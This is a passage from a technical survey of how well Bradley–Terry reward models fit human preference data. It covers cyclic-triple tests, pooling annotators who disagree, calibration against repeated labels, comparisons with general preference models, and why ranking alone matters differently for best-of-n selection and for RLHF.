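| 0.82 | SST | 15.1% |
| 0.70 | MST | 20.7% |
| 0.55 | WST | 27.7% |
| 0.40 | None (a cycle) | 34.7% |

A cyclic rate below one quarter is not evidence for Bradley–Terry. The second and third rows both violate the model, but no amount of data would make the test reject reliably in either. Prompts with clear favourites can also mask cycles in other prompts by lowering the overall rate. Suppose that some prompts have a true cycle in which the favourite in each pair wins two thirds of the time, which gives a cyclic rate of one third, and that the rest follow the first row. The overall rate exceeds one quarter only if more than 61 percent of prompts have the cycle. If every prompt has it, about 180 prompts give 80 percent power.

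The test also depends on the labels being independent. If one consistent person judges all three pairs, no cycle will appear, whatever other people prefer. But if A is always shown before B, B before C, and C before A, annotators who always pick the first response will produce a cycle.

Hui and Berberich (2017) used a suitable design for search results in *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing*. For each of 12 queries, crowd workers compared all 66 pairs of 12 documents. Each pair received at least three judgments, and the researchers took the majority answer. On average, 96 percent of the 220 triples per query were transitive, compared with 75 percent if coin flips had decided the answers. The remaining 4 percent were cyclic, which is well within the limit for MST. But the documents came in equal numbers from three grades of relevance, so many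 comparisons had a clear answer, which would keep the cyclic rate low even if the close comparisons violated MST.

When workers could also call two documents equivalent, only 75 percent of triples were transitive. The figure was 98 percent for triples without ties and 32 percent for those with at least two. A triple with two ties cannot be a cycle, but it can still be intransitive, because people may miss the small differences between A and B and between B and C yet notice the larger one between A and C. An analyst should therefore count ties separately from cycles.

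More recent checks mostly test language models as judges. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports cyclic rates between 4.7 and 15.3 percent for three judge models, all below the 25 percent expected from random choices. With repeated choices, an analyst can test SST more directly. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) measures how far p_ik falls short of the larger of p_ij and p_jk, and rejects SST for nearly all combinations of model and data set. This should concern developers who use language models as annotators, but the choices include moral dilemmas, so the result may not carry over to judgments of response quality.

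### Pooling people who disagree

Developers usually combine the labels of many annotators and fit one reward function to all of them. As noted earlier, the combined preferences can be cyclic even if each person's are not. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) give an example with three people in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*. One ranks the responses A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If a randomly chosen person judges each pair, the probability of a cyclic triple is

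(2/3)³ + (1/3)³ = 1/3.

If one person judges all three pairs in a triple, disagreement between people cannot produce a cycle. An analyst who collects both these triples and triples in which different people judge each pair can therefore distinguish cycles that come from disagreement between people from cycles within individuals.

One third is the highest possible rate for any population of people with transitive preferences. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* gives the inequality that all such populations satisfy:

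p_AB + p_BC − p_AC ≤ 1,

for every choice of A, B and C. In the notation of the cycle test, it keeps x + y − z between −½ and ½. The term added to ¼ in the formula for cycles is at most a third of the square of this sum, or 1/12. The limit also covers annotators who each follow Bradley–Terry with their own scores, because adding random noise to each score produces a ranking every time. A rate significantly above one third would therefore show that disagreement between people is not the only cause of the cycles.

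This inequality neither implies WST nor follows from it. The three people above satisfy the inequality but violate WST. If A always beats B, B always beats C, and A and C are even, WST holds, but the left-hand side is 1.5, which violates the inequality, so no population of people with transitive preferences could produce these results.

Disagreement does not always lead to a cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, without exact ties, a reward function can reproduce all the majority preferences if and only if they contain no cycle.

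Annotators can also agree on the ranking but differ in how consistently they follow it. Suppose A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and every annotator follows Bradley–Terry, but half multiply the score differences by 3 and half by 0.5. Overall, they prefer A to B and B to C with probability 0.788, from which Bradley–Terry predicts that they prefer A to C with probability 0.932. The actual probability is 0.864. The combined preferences still satisfy SST because the average of the two logistic curves is an increasing link function. Differences in consistency therefore change only the link function, unlike differences in ranking, which can rule out every link function. *PEBS* (2026) estimates a separate adjustment for each annotator to account for differences in calibration.

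A reward model can give a very misleading summary of a population whose preferences are cyclic. Suppose that 34 percent of people rank three responses A, B, C, another 33 percent rank them B, C, A, and the remaining 33 percent rank them C, A, B. If training compares all pairs equally often, A receives the highest reward, and a language model trained only to maximize the reward will always produce A, although 66 percent of people prefer C to A. A small change in the group sizes would put another response first. Munos and colleagues instead train the language model towards a Nash equilibrium, a mix of responses that no other mix beats more than half the time. In this example, the equilibrium uses each response about a third of the time.

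Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof that, when annotators differ, identifying their types requires rankings of at least three responses, so pairwise labels alone are not enough. Rankings can show a cycle in the combined preferences only if several people rank the same responses.

To measure the effect of such misfit, *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) splits a reward model's excess loss, the loss above that of the true probabilities, into two parts. The embedding loss arises when the network represents different responses as identical. The agreement cost arises when no reward fits the remaining probabilities. For the three-person cycle, the best reward scores all responses equally, and its excess loss is 0.057 per comparison. This is all embedding loss if the network cannot tell the responses apart, and all agreement cost if it can.

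In joke ratings, sushi rankings and MT-Bench votes, the agreement cost rose as the representation became more detailed. A wrong link function also raises the agreement cost, so the increase does not measure how common cycles are. The MT-Bench data also have fewer than three votes per pair of responses, so treating the observed vote shares as true probabilities counts sampling noise as misfit.

Dong and colleagues also report that the total excess loss was often lowest for a representation of intermediate size. A more detailed version of a representation can express every reward that the coarser one can, so adding detail cannot raise the lowest achievable total. The increase beyond intermediate size must come from how they fitted or evaluated the rewards, and is not a reason to prefer a less detailed representation.

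### Calibration against repeated labels

A reward model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often people prefer one response to the other. To check this, an analyst groups held-out pairs by σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), the predicted probability that a person prefers y to y′. Among pairs with a prediction near 0.80, people should prefer y in about 80 percent of judgments.

One label per pair is enough to check this average, but errors in opposite directions can cancel out. If the model predicts 80 percent agreement for a group of pairs, the average will match even if people agree with the model 60 percent of the time on half of the pairs and always on the other half. With at least two labels per pair, the unbiased estimate from the spectral test can measure the squared error without counting sampling noise as misfit.

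Some data sets have enough labels for this. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) lists averages of 3.5 labels per pair for HelpSteer2, 4.0 for MultiPref and 7.56 for a set of Reddit summaries. Four labels give little information about a single pair, since the estimate of a true rate of 0.80 has a standard error of 0.20. The average over 1,000 such pairs has a standard error of about 0.006.

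A calibration check tests the link function and the network together, but the shape of the error can suggest which is at fault. If multiplying all the rewards by one number corrects the predictions, Bradley–Terry may be right and the network too confident or too cautious. If the correction needs a different increasing curve, the logistic link may be wrong. But random errors in the rewards also flatten the calibration curve, because a predicted gap is more likely to be large when the errors widen it.

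*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the logistic formula by assuming that the perceived difference in quality between two responses has a logistic distribution whose mean is the reward difference and whose scale is one. Bradley–Terry still holds if the scale varies only between prompts, because the rewards for each prompt can be divided by that prompt's scale. It fails if the scale varies between pairs of responses to the same prompt, because the probabilities then depend on a score difference divided by a number specific to the pair, as in the formula for MST.

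More data will not correct a misspecified model. In a simulation, Pukdee and colleagues trained networks on preferences that satisfied Bradley–Terry and on preferences altered to violate it. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points when the preferences satisfied Bradley–Terry, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 when they violated it. The networks came about equally close to the best Bradley–Terry rewards in both cases.

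Published calibration results for real reward models are harder to interpret. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) compares predicted and observed preferences for two open reward models. It then recalibrates them on half of the data by replacing each prediction with the observed rate for its group. Recalibration makes the average predictions match the observed rates whether or not Bradley–Terry holds, so good calibration afterwards is not evidence that it holds.

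If the training loss subtracts a margin from the reward difference, the network learns larger differences, and σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)) no longer estimates the preference probability. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the developers of Llama 2 used such a margin when annotators expressed a strong preference, and dropped it for Llama 3.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* finds that a small group of reward models matches vote shares better than any single deterministic model could. The deterministic model in this comparison assigns probability 1 to the majority choice, so if people split 60/40, its squared error is 0.16. A single Bradley–Terry reward model can predict 0.60 and have no error, so the result does not show that several reward functions are necessary.

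The observed rates depend on who provides the labels. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed inconsistent annotators in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the majority judgment of harm changed for 18.6 percent of prompts. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) notes that most data sets have too few raters per pair to estimate probabilities reliably, and instead uses ten labels from a language model on each of 1,000 prompts. These labels measure how much one model's answers vary rather than how much people disagree.

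### Comparison with general preference models

A general preference model, like the second preference model in *CharacterFlywheel*, reads both responses and predicts the winner directly. If it predicts held-out choices better than a reward model of the same size and training, the reward model's assumption that each response has a single score might be the reason. But the gain could also come from reading the responses side by side.

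Munos and colleagues trained a preference model and a reward model, each with 3 billion parameters, on 92,820 comparisons of summaries. The preference model was about 78 percent accurate on the test set, and the reward model about 76 percent. These figures are the highest points on the two learning curves, so they are probably slightly optimistic. The small difference suggests that the reward assumption has no large effect on accuracy in this task.

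In *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024), the network represents each response separately as a list of numbers, which avoids the side-by-side comparison. It then combines two lists with a generalization of the formula u_i v_j − u_j v_i. On RewardBench, a test of reward models, the average score rose from 74.9 to 82.3 percent with a base model of 2 billion parameters, and from 90.6 to 91.9 percent with one of 8 billion.

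These gains are not evidence of cyclic preferences, because each RewardBench item has one chosen and one rejected response, so some reward function could answer every item correctly. The more flexible network probably learned the task more easily. The gain was much smaller with the stronger base model, and the Bradley–Terry version scored higher on the safety items with the smaller base model and on the reasoning items with the larger one.

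In a second experiment, the general model predicted preferences in artificial cycles with 100 percent accuracy, while the reward model reached 50 to 63 percent. The researchers built the cycles from UltraFeedback by using a different criterion for each comparison, for example honesty for one and helpfulness for another. A reward model ranks the responses, and any ranking of three responses gets at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle right, so its accuracy can't exceed 67 percent. The experiment shows that the general model can represent cycles, but it doesn't show that cycles are common in real data.

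The researchers also used both models to train language models. In all 12 comparisons, training with the general model led to a higher win rate on AlpacaEval. It also led to longer answers, and after AlpacaEval adjusted for length, the Bradley–Terry version had the higher win rate in 10 of the 12. These results give no clear reason to abandon Bradley–Terry for training.

A better comparison would use a model that contains Bradley–Terry as a special case and adds only a cyclic part. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) proposes such a model. Looking for cycles requires evaluating it on prompts that have at least three responses, where different people have judged the pairs.

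Held-out accuracy also depends on where the labels come from. Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on four data sets and tested them on UltraFeedback, using labels produced by another reward model. Accuracy ranged from 74 to 82 percent. Because the test labels followed a reward function by construction, the experiment can show which training data transfer best, but not whether human preferences fit a reward function.

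### When the right order is enough

In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun and Shen (2024) defend reward models on different grounds. They argue that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly, so the exact probabilities do not matter. Ordinary binary classifiers can also learn such a ranking, and Sun and Shen compare them with Bradley–Terry models in more than 12,000 experimental setups.

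The argument works when a developer generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, because any increasing transformation of the rewards leads to the same choice. It is weaker for reinforcement learning. The standard objective adds a penalty for moving away from the original language model. Raheja and Pochhi give the solution, in which the trained model produces each response with probability proportional to

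(original probability) × exp(r/β),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that three responses start out equally likely and β is 1. With rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the trained model chooses the best response 67 percent of the time. With rewards of 0, 1 and 4, which give the same order, it does so 94 percent of the time.

A correct order must also exist, and when preferences are cyclic there is none. The fitted order then depends on how often each response appears in the training data, because the scores from a misspecified Bradley–Terry model depend on how often each pair is compared. In the three-person cycle, the reward model ranks A first if the training data rarely contain C, the only response that usually beats A. If the data rarely contain A, it ranks B first. The order can therefore change when a developer collects comparisons of responses from a later version of the language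 model, even if nobody's preferences have changed.
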